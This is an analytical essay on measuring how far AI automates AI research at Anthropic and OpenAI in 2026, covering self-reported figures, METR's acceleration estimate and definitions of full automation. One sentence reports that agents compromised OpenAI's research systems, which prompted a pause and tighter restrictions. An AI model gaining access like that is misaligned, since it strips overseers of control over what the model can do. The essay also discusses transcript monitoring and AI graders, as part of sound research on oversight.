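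Some evidence suggests that agents' code can need less repair than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents with similar human ones, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers later undid 6.1% of the changes made by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes. But changes can cause trouble without anyone undoing them, and the people using Codex may have given it easier work in ways the matching didn't capture. Of the five agents, GitHub's Copilot drew the most human reviews and requests for changes, so the amount of review a study misses could depend on which agent people used, even among tools from the same period.

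## What do Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures count?

OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on automated research eleven days apart in September 2026. They used different parts of Epoch AI's June proposal. Anthropic graded its research work on the proposal's 0-to-5 scale and reported the percentage that AI leads. OpenAI sorted what its agents write into the proposal's six categories of task, and also reported how long the agents run and how often they succeed. Anthropic's main figure therefore describes the company's work, while most of OpenAI's figures describe its agents.

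### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic released its figures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic described its methods so that other companies could measure the same things.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built its task list from about 15,000 model-development tasks found in its own work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Each detailed category covers about 40 sampled tasks on average, and there are roughly six times as many categories as Epoch AI has tasks.

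Claude then studied how staff do this work and how much AI takes part in it. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Work at level 4, meaning Claude "leads" it, made up about 26% of the total in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, but none was at level 5, which requires no human involvement.

An evaluator who builds a list of tasks from records doesn't have to think of every task in advance. If engineers often write to each other about stalled agents, the sample can include restarting agents, a task that someone brainstorming a list might forget. But the sample can include only work that left a written trace. An agent logs every command, while a researcher who decides on her next experiment during a walk leaves no record of it. Gaps like this would make AI's share look too large. Slack could have the opposite effect,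 because it is largely people talking to each other, and discussion may take up more of the sample than of the working day.

### Work just below the threshold

At least 64% of Anthropic's work was at level 3, where AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. The reported share therefore depends heavily on how the judge distinguishes level 3 from level 4.

Suppose levels 3 and 4 together make up 90% of the work, and the judge wrongly puts a tenth of the level-3 work into level 4 but gets everything else right. If the reported level-4 share is 26%, the true share would be about 19%. If the judge instead put a tenth of the level-4 work into level 3, the true share would be about 29%. The second error is smaller because there is less level-4 work to misjudge.

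The threshold can also make the change since February look larger than it was, because a category counts for nothing at level 3 and in full at level 4. If most of the work was already at level 3 in February, the average level might have risen only from about 3 to 3.3. The step from close direction to a broad request matters, since it gives the person time for something else. But a reader who sees only "less than 1%" and "26%" might think that Claude had barely taken part in the research six months earlier.

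Another weakness is that a Claude model graded the work. It might share blind spots with the Claude models it was grading, or accept their accounts of what they had done too readily. The Korean article *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* suggests that a third party or another company's model should check the grader.

Part of that check would take one person 189 hours, or about five working weeks, at half an hour for each of the 378 detailed categories. Several people could grade the same categories independently, which would show how often they disagree about level 4 and whether Claude tends to grade higher than they do. Checking whether the written evidence describes the work accurately would take longer. IT之家 notes that the measures are still prototypes, and that comparisons between companies would need a common method and independent verification.

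### Hours now or hours before AI

The 26% also depends on how the index weights each category, for example by the hours the work takes now or the hours it took before AI. IT之家 describes the sampling and the grading but not the weights. Records from July 2026 suit current hours better, because pre-AI hours would have to be estimated.

The choice between current and pre-AI weights would greatly change what 26% implies. The table shows two versions of an invented company, the first reporting its share under current weights and the second under pre-AI weights. In both, agents have cut the human time on AI-led tasks to a quarter of what it was and left everything else unchanged.

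| | 26% of current hours | 26% of pre-AI hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours before AI on tasks it now leads | 1,040 | 260 |
| Weekly hours now on those tasks | 260 | 65 |
| Weekly hours on everything else | 740 | 740 |
| AI-led share under pre-AI weights | 58% | 26% |
| AI-led share under current weights | 26% | 8% |
| Speed-up | 1.78 | 1.24 |

Both versions could truthfully say that AI leads 26% of their work, but only the first has saved nearly half of its staff's time. If the index instead weighted all 378 detailed categories equally, 26% would mean about 98 categories, and nobody could work out the hours from it.

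An evaluator could classify the reading of an agent's log in three ways. She could reasonably treat it as part of the task the agent did, since people still supervise under the definition of level 4. She could list it as a separate task that people lead. Or she could leave it out, for example because a security team does it and the sample covers only model development. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes around 50 to human reviewers, who may well not count as researchers.

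If the first version of the invented company spends another 100 hours a week reading logs, its AI-led share depends on how an evaluator counts those hours. The share is 33% if they count as part of the AI-led tasks, 24% if log reading counts as a separate task, and 26% if the evaluator leaves it out. The true speed-up is 1.62 in all three cases, but an evaluator who left out the log reading would calculate 1.78.

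### New work on the list

The comparison with February also depends on whether Anthropic used the same list of categories for both months. It drew the list from July's records, which include any work that people and agents had taken up since February. If it applied that list to February, some categories may have described work that hardly existed at the time. If it used a different list for February, the rise reflects both AI taking over existing work and changes in the work itself.

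New work could account for much of the rise. For example, AI might lead 1% of a company's work in February. By August it might lead 10% of that same work, plus new work equal to 22% of the original total. AI would then lead 32 parts out of 122, or 26%, although people would still lead nine tenths of what they were doing in February. This much new work is plausible, since Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that nobody would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

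The kind of work matters as well as the amount. Wheatley explains that one risk is AI moving from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. A rise in the index doesn't by itself show that this has happened, because the 26% could consist entirely of debugging, monitoring and routine analysis, or it could include decisions about what to study next. A breakdown by category would show this better than the total, and Anthropic's hierarchy would make one easy to produce.

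Anthropic also found that, in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety research received 6% of the computing power used for AI R&D and 12% of the part used for AI-led AI R&D. The AI-led part therefore used at most about half of the computing power, since otherwise its safety research alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. This doesn't limit the share of the work that AI led, because a single training run can occupy more chips than thousands of small tasks. Anthropic similarly warns that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. It also calls the percentages conservative, because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities.

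### Running time is not output

OpenAI's best-known figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Until June, its agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked.

The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. The two are easy to confuse. Fortune (2026) quotes the figure correctly, among details of how AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. Business Report also gives it correctly, but its headline, *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, equates running time with work done.

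The two can differ widely. An agent that watches a training run from six in the evening until ten the next morning runs for 16 hours, or two agent-workdays. A person who looked at the same run for two minutes every hour would spend about half an hour on it. An agent that pursues a mistaken idea all day adds an agent-workday. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast, they could do the same research in half as many agent-workdays, so the figure might fall because the agents had improved.

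Use also varies widely around the average. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the daily bills of top researchers in the November report at $23,000. If nine people each use one agent-workday a day and a tenth person uses 22, the average is 3.1. The tenth person's agents run for a total of 176 hours a day, equivalent to more than seven running around the clock. She can't closely read everything they do, though her nine colleagues might be able to with their own agents.

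OpenAI says it counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A company with a narrower definition would have fewer human workdays to divide by, and could report a higher ratio for the same agents. OpenAI also says its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, because the tools keep changing.

In November OpenAI reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. This time it listed agent usage under "Inputs", next to researchers' time, and put code, experiments and an index of model capabilities under "Outputs". Running time belongs under inputs because it is closer to a factory's machine hours than to the number of goods the factory makes. But the increase matters for review work whether or not the agents achieved much. At the invented rate used earlier, ten minutes of reading for every hour an agent runs, a researcher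 would now need 7.6 hours a day to read every log.

Some of the agents' time probably goes to work that nobody did before. OpenAI cites the 3.1 figure in an essay for business customers, under the heading "More work becomes worth doing". So a reader can't subtract agent-workdays from human work as if each one replaced a day a researcher would have spent on the same task.

### What agents write and what people read

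OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by the kind of research work it served. It measured the output in tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read and write. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

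This breakdown gives more detail about the content of the work than Anthropic's single percentage, but token counts are a poor measure of importance. An agent might write 100,000 tokens of code to run an experiment that another agent proposed in 500. Even if agents chose every experiment at OpenAI, planning could still make up less than 1% of their output. Planning's small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

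Token counts don't measure how long people spend on review, because reading produces no tokens. If an agent writes a long program and a researcher studies it for two hours before approving it with one word, the count is almost the same as if she had approved it unread. A high count also doesn't mean that people read a lot. They may skim an agent's 200-page log but spend an afternoon on ten lines of code that will affect the next big training run.

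When agents do the reviewing, their output is counted, but none of Epoch AI's six categories is specifically for overseeing agents. An agent that reads other agents' logs to find faulty experiments would probably fall under Analyze. More tokens in that category could therefore mean that agents are studying more results or that they are checking each other more.

OpenAI has better evidence of saved human time from the teams that support its researchers. Several of these teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so that it could improve other systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help.

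To OpenAI's knowledge, the questions hadn't moved to another support channel run by people. This makes it more likely that agents answered them, and colleagues also report that agents are very good at solving such problems. But OpenAI may also have made its infrastructure more reliable, and a pause in some training from late July may have left researchers with fewer problems to ask about.

Even if agents answered all the missing questions, the number of posts doesn't show the net time saved. Suppose there are 40 fewer posts a day, and each used to take a support engineer 15 minutes. The engineers save ten hours. If the 40 researchers each spend an extra five minutes explaining the problem to an agent and trying its suggestions, that takes more than three hours, so the net saving is just under seven. That would still be a clear gain, and a more convincing one than a rise in agent running time,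 because it is based on work that people have stopped doing.

A count of activity, such as the number of experiments, can include new work. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But on 20 July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. It restored the service with more restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the chips used for reinforcement learning runs on Astra-class models, its most advanced, were used to test improvements to safety and security.

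Those runs were valuable, but the incident had made many of them necessary. If a company counts them together with other experiments, cleaning up after agents can look like faster research. OpenAI identified the tests in its account of the pause, so readers at least know about these. It also points out that researchers' computing power has grown a lot since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

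### Success depends on what people delegate

A success rate measures results more directly than running time does. OpenAI's September report grouped delegated tasks by how long they would take a person. In several of these groups, success rates, as judged by an AI agent, generally rose between January and July.

In the November report, OpenAI found that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes these as delegated tasks, which matters because researchers decide what to delegate.

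People have good reason to choose carefully which tasks they delegate to agents. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If a team delegated only these two kinds of task and one in five was a check, agents would succeed 36% of the time. If the team learned from experience and made three in five of the tasks checks, the success rate would rise to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

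But OpenAI's researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks during the year. That would tend to lower the rate even as agents improved, particularly if people gave them harder work within each range of task lengths. So the doubling to 46% could overstate or understate the improvement. To separate improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks, OpenAI could give old and new agents the same set of tasks, or calculate what October's rate would have been with March's mix of tasks.

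Its judge also leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If agents succeed in 40 sessions out of 100 and fail in 40, and the judge can't classify the other 20, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The uncertain sessions are unlikely to be typical, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an interpretation of an experiment is sound. Interpreting experiments also usually needs more human review.

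The September rate also counts a task as a success even if a person stepped in to help, while the November rate excludes such help. People had stepped in on over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks counted in the September rate. If agents succeeded at 60% of tasks that long, they would have completed fewer than 30% alone. Readers who compare the two rates could mistake the change of definition for a change in the agents.

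A higher success rate speeds up work the most when tasks take little time to specify and check. Suppose a researcher delegates three-hour tasks, spends half an hour specifying and checking each one, and does the task herself from the start whenever the agent fails. At March's 23% success rate, each task takes her 2.81 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.07. At October's 46%, it takes 2.12 hours, a speed-up of 1.42. But if specifying and checking took an hour and a half, the October average would be 3.12 hours, slightly longer than doing the task herself. In practice she might fix many of the failures with a short correction, so the real gain could be larger.

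Success rates also help to interpret OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet this definition and still fail often. The October rate suggests that when researchers gave the agent half a day's work, it needed help or failed slightly more often than it succeeded alone.

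### Researchers' time and the value of agents

None of these counts directly shows how people at OpenAI spend their days, which OpenAI's November report covers in a section called "Where researchers allocate their time". Figures on time use come closest to what is needed to measure review work, because they describe people rather than agents.

How well records of researchers' time capture the new work that automation creates depends on their categories. If a researcher can choose only between stages such as design, coding and analysis, she has to record the time she spends reading an agent's log under one of them. Suppose her time on analysis rises from 8 hours a week to 16. She may be studying twice as many results, or she may be spending the extra 8 hours checking whether her agents ran the experiments correctly. A company could tell these apart only if it separately recorded the time spent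 specifying, steering and checking the agents' work.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff about the value of the agents. The median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. If that is the most such a respondent would give up, a team of ten without the agents would get about as much done as a team of six with them. Each of the six would then be worth

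1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.67

people working without the agents.

This estimate should already include the time spent on review. The six who remain have to write the instructions, read the logs and fix the mistakes, and a respondent who thinks this would take most of the team's time has less reason to give up four colleagues. The result also falls within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR found when it asked technical workers how much more valuable AI had made their work.

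OpenAI's survey also shows that agent-workdays are a misleading measure of output. If each of the 5.7 agent-workdays were worth a day of a researcher's work, a researcher with agents would do the work of 6.7 people. A team could then give up 85% of its members and get as much done as before, but the median respondent would give up less than half that proportion.

The survey respondents were guessing about a trade that nobody will make. They may have pictured losing the least productive 40% of the team, in which case the agents are worth less than the formula implies. They may also have thought that a team could manage without some of its work for three months but not for three years. Their answers also depend on whether they compared frontier agents with no agents or with slightly older ones. And they were answering their employer's questions about its own product, as Anthropic's staff did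 in 2025.

A gain of 1.67 for each person would make research only about 1.32 times as fast, assuming Redwood Research's guess of 0.55 for the labour exponent and no extra computing power. OpenAI doesn't expect progress to keep up with its measures of activity. It wrote in September that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power also limits progress. It also cautioned that although lines of code are easy to count, nobody yet knows how closely such counts track research progress.

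### Comparing the two companies

Anthropic's 26% is a share of its model-development work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents. If a company delegated 57% of its work and agents finished 46% of that unaided, they would have completed about 26% of the total. If it delegated only 5%, then at the same success rate they would have completed about 2%. Without knowing what share of its work OpenAI delegated, we can't tell which company has automated more.

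Each company's figures are more useful for tracking that company over time. Anthropic's rise from less than 1% to 26% would be hard to explain by the judge's errors alone if the judge and the definitions stayed the same. At OpenAI, several measures changed together, including running time, success rates, and requests for human support. The decline in support requests is especially useful because agents can't cause it merely by running longer or writing more. These changes are good evidence that agents took on much more technical work at both companies during 2026.

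The companies' figures are much weaker evidence about how much human work is left. Anthropic's index classifies a task as AI-led whether a person supervises it for five minutes or five hours. OpenAI's counts of running time and tokens grow when agents do more, even if people have to spend longer checking their work. An outsider therefore can't derive either company's speed-up from its headline figure. OpenAI's survey gives a rough estimate of its speed-up, but that estimate is based only on its own staff's opinions.

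Both companies also rely on their own records and on AI judges, so outsiders need some way to check the results. Anthropic has promised independent evaluators access to its data, but that doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

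## Can the pace of progress be measured instead?

METR's assessment of Anthropic focused on how fast the company's models are improving, rather than how much of the work AI does. Measuring results is appealing because it doesn't require a list of tasks. If agents create new tasks for researchers, the result already includes any effect those tasks have on progress, even if nobody listed them.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a METR interview in which an Anthropic researcher said that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that AI has led them to test many more. To calculate an automated share, an evaluator would have to decide whether the extra experiments belong on the list and how much weight to give them. A measure of results includes them only to the extent that they lead to better models. If they are pointless, they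 lower the company's measured progress, because the time people spend reading their logs delays other work.

### METR's estimate

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR staff use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

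The main public evidence is a capability index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI publishes. An index of this kind puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability)).

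A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, one 2 units better 88%, and one 4 units better 98%. So near the top of a benchmark, even a large gain in ability raises the score very little. METR notes this is a growing problem with Anthropic's benchmarks, as the company's models now get most of the questions right.

METR estimated that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other analysis choices, such as different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

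The estimate also depends on which models are included. If an index that normally rises by 10 points a year makes a one-time jump of 9 points, it rises by 19 points that year and then returns to rising by 10 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with a jump when the Mythos model arrived and no lasting change in pace. METR was also able to include models that Anthropic used internally, dating them from when most employees got access. Including these models made a lasting change look more likely and raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

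When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said they wouldn't be surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Some close observers had predicted less than a doubling. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

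### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

An index can rise faster for reasons unrelated to automation, so METR considered other explanations. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Steady growth in compute was already contributing to the earlier pace of progress, so only faster growth could explain an acceleration. Hiring was harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher thought it was probably the biggest factor.

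METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions add up and the pace doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the original pace and everything else 0.2 times. Without AI's contribution, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as it was originally. If the pace had risen to only 1.3 times the original, AI would have added 0.24 times the original pace.

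The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers can follow METR in setting training compute aside, but the redaction prevents them from checking how METR weighed AI against hiring and other changes.

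METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say where redactions mattered. It listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up. That reason is plausible, but an outsider can't tell which redactions it justifies. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

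### What an index leaves out

Well-specified tasks are only part of research. Benchmark questions usually need clear answers so that developers can grade them. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex work. For example, an agent may become much better at making a program run faster, which a test can confirm in minutes. Choosing a research direction for the next year is harder to grade, and good choices might not become more common.

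AI R&D also includes safety research, whose results a capability index doesn't measure. If a company moved half its safety researchers to capabilities research, its index might rise faster without any further automation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

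The index also doesn't show which work AI has taken over. The same rise could come from agents that write all the code or from agents that choose better experiments. METR learned more from interviews, in which staff said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw "signs of life". The index alone would not have shown this limit, which matters a great deal for how much human work is left.

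An index is also slow to reveal a change. Suppose it usually rises by 1 point a month, any model's score may be wrong by 3 points in either direction, and the pace doubles. After one month, scores are only 1 point above the old trend, a gap that could easily be error. After six months they are 6 points above it, and the change is much clearer. If it also takes four months to turn research into a finished model, about ten months pass before the company learns that its research has sped up.

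Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that such a delay had already happened.

### When review becomes the limit

A hypothetical research team shows how the automated share can keep rising after acceleration has stopped. Before AI, its engineers complete 10 experiments a week. Senior researchers review every result before anyone builds on it, and they could review 20 a week. The team has plenty of chips.

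AI then takes over more of the engineers' tasks, without taking any of their time. The share in the table is based on the engineers' original task list and pre-AI weights.

| | Automated share | Experiments completed per week | Experiments reviewed per week | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 75% | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 90% | 100 | 20 | 2 |

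In the first year, the share rises to 50% and the pace of progress doubles. After that, the share climbs to 90% but the pace stays the same, because the senior researchers have no time to review more results. This is a strict form of Amdahl's law. By the third year, 80 experiments a week go unreviewed.

A forecaster who saw only the automated share would expect research to be going ten times as fast. Measuring only the pace of progress would show that it had levelled off, but not whether the AI had stopped improving or the team had run out of chips or reviewers. To find the cause, the forecaster would need to know about the backlog and how long each review takes.

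Suppose the team then builds a tool that halves the human time needed for each review. The team can now review 40 experiments a week, and progress rises to four times the original pace, but the automated share doesn't change because the original list covered only engineering. Without the tool, the team could still double the number of results it uses by reviewing only half of them. The index might at first rise just as much, and the difference would appear later if the researchers had built on wrong results.

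Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. The details are redacted, so outsiders can't see how METR assessed human review.

### Research without the people

The effect of automation can also be defined by how fast research would go if the company lost its staff. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses such a definition for forecasting. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), she considers AI R&D fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% fairly arbitrary and warns that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the exact definition can easily double or triple the forecast.

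She also describes three milestones in the automation of AI research. At "adequacy", AI can make some progress on its own, however slowly. At "parity", losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", progress would speed up if the people left, much as a human partner doesn't help a chess computer.

Cotra compares this with farming. If farmers gave up their machines, their yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without farmers the yields would fall by 100%, because tractors can't run a farm alone. Farming has therefore not even reached adequacy. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other, so neither loss measures the machines' share of the work.

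Ryan Greenblatt instead asks when AI will help a company's researchers as much as if they all worked ten times faster but couldn't use advanced AI. The speed-up covers everything they do, including thinking and meetings, as it does in Redwood Research's formula for the pace of research. It is a much larger change than having ten times as many employees, because ten people who have to coordinate rarely get ten times as much done as one.

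A company could pass Greenblatt's test long before Cotra's. Suppose its AI has the same effect as making everyone work ten times as fast. With Redwood Research's guess of 0.55 for the labour exponent and no extra chips, research would go about 3.5 times as fast as without AI, so losing the AI would slow it by about 72%. If the agents got hopelessly stuck without people, losing the staff would stop research entirely. The company would reach parity, and so pass Greenblatt's test, once AI alone could sustain more than 28% of the current pace. To meet Cotra's definition, AI alone would have to sustain more than 75%.

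Neither definition depends on a task list, so both still work when jobs change. In the hypothetical 100-hour project, people end up spending 35 hours on review, and nobody has to decide whether those hours count as coding or as a separate category. The review was essential if firing the people would let the agents' unreviewed mistakes ruin the project, but it contributed little if the project would go almost as well without them, even though it took up half of the remaining human time. Greenblatt's comparison also accounts for review, because the time people spend checking AI's work reduces how much the AI is worth to them.

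This is hard to test because no company will fire its whole technical staff to see what happens. Cotra points out that even adequacy would be hard to notice, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just do the work. In April she thought AI agents had probably not reached adequacy and that progress would stop within weeks if they were left to do the research alone, but she wasn't certain.

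A company could try a smaller test by letting agents run one project for a month without human help. But a month may be too short, since the agents could follow plans that people had already made and make mistakes that cause trouble only later. Staff on other projects would also still maintain the computing cluster and make decisions that the agents relied on.

Greenblatt's definition is no easier to test, because nobody can make researchers think ten times faster. An evaluator could take AI away from some of them, but METR's second trial showed how unwilling people are to work without it. The comparison would also get harder over time. If agents wrote most of a company's code, people who had to maintain it without AI might do worse than if agents had never been used.

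Instead, one can try to work backwards from the pace of progress, as Cotra did after METR published its estimate. Her calculation starts with overall progress going twice as fast because of AI. Better algorithms are only one source of that progress, alongside larger training runs, so she reasons that algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. In her simple model, labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so

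labour speed-up = (acceleration of algorithmic progress)².

This gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She then raises it to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and maintaining the pace takes more and more work.

This is close to the result of informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, whose average answer in October was that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their work about 12-fold. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since people voted with emoji reactions and technical workers have overestimated such gains before. The calculation also depends heavily on its starting figure. With METR's low figure of 1.3 instead of 2, and the same assumptions about algorithms and labour, the speed-up would be only about 2.1 to 2.6 times before allowing for harder ideas.

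### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration

These distinctions matter in practice because Anthropic's safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for automated R&D. Zinner explains that the company can meet it in two ways. The first is close to Cotra's definition and requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second applies if Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two.

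The second requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes this doubling from a doubling of researchers' productivity. Kwa made the same distinction when he argued that his estimate of a more than 2-times gain for Anthropic's researchers was consistent with the company's statement that its overall R&D gain fell "well short of" 2.

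The threshold lets Anthropic respond to a large acceleration before AI can replace its staff. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the company's February risk report for not considering that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR also thought the report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed it.

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, covered February to July. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds noticeably less conviction behind the rating, because the models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests. That made the pace of progress more important as evidence. Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators, which are meant to give an early sign of a change, suggested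 progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a true figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. It thought the public report understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

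METR's criticism was more about how Anthropic described the evidence than about the danger at the time. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

The evidence is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter much. The choice of baseline can change the result by more than that. Anthropic's policy compares progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff were already using agents. If AI sped up progress by 10% on average over the baseline period, 1.9 times the baseline would be 2.09 times the pace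 without AI. But if the fastest sustained period without much AI help was 15% faster than METR's baseline, 1.9 times the baseline would be only 1.65 times the pace of that period.

After reading METR's November assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in its filing of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" it. On 9 November, in a document about its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in another filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research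 is heading.

Relying on expectations partly solves the problem of delay, because a company that waits for its index to show an acceleration may already have spent months using the resulting models to build their successors. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a past trend. METR's list of redacted evidence includes forecasts of how future models will score, and Anthropic doesn't specify in its filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

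Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Its policy includes plans to record critical AI development activity and to use AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour by both people and AI systems. This monitoring will create more work for staff, but because its purpose is safety, that work may not raise a capability index.

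## How could new tasks be brought into the count?

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D. Five involve experiments, such as testing how well AI performs research tasks, and two rely on staff surveys. Three track a company's daily research, and the other four describe its staff, spending and rules. Chan and colleagues also expected people's work to change, perhaps towards checking that AI had designed and run experiments correctly.

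One of the survey questions asks staff how AI has changed their daily tasks in recent months. The answers could reveal new kinds of work, but not how many hours that work takes. Five of the other metrics could help estimate those hours.

### Tracking researchers' time

The most direct way to count new tasks is to record how researchers spend their day. Software would use AI to classify the activity on each researcher's screen, an idea Chan and colleagues nickname "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time tracker. They suggest eight categories for ordinary research, including writing code and meetings, and three for working with AI: directing it, reviewing its output and debugging it. The company would report the mean and median percentage of time spent on each category.

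In the 100-hour project, such a record would show that people now spend half their time on specifying and checking.

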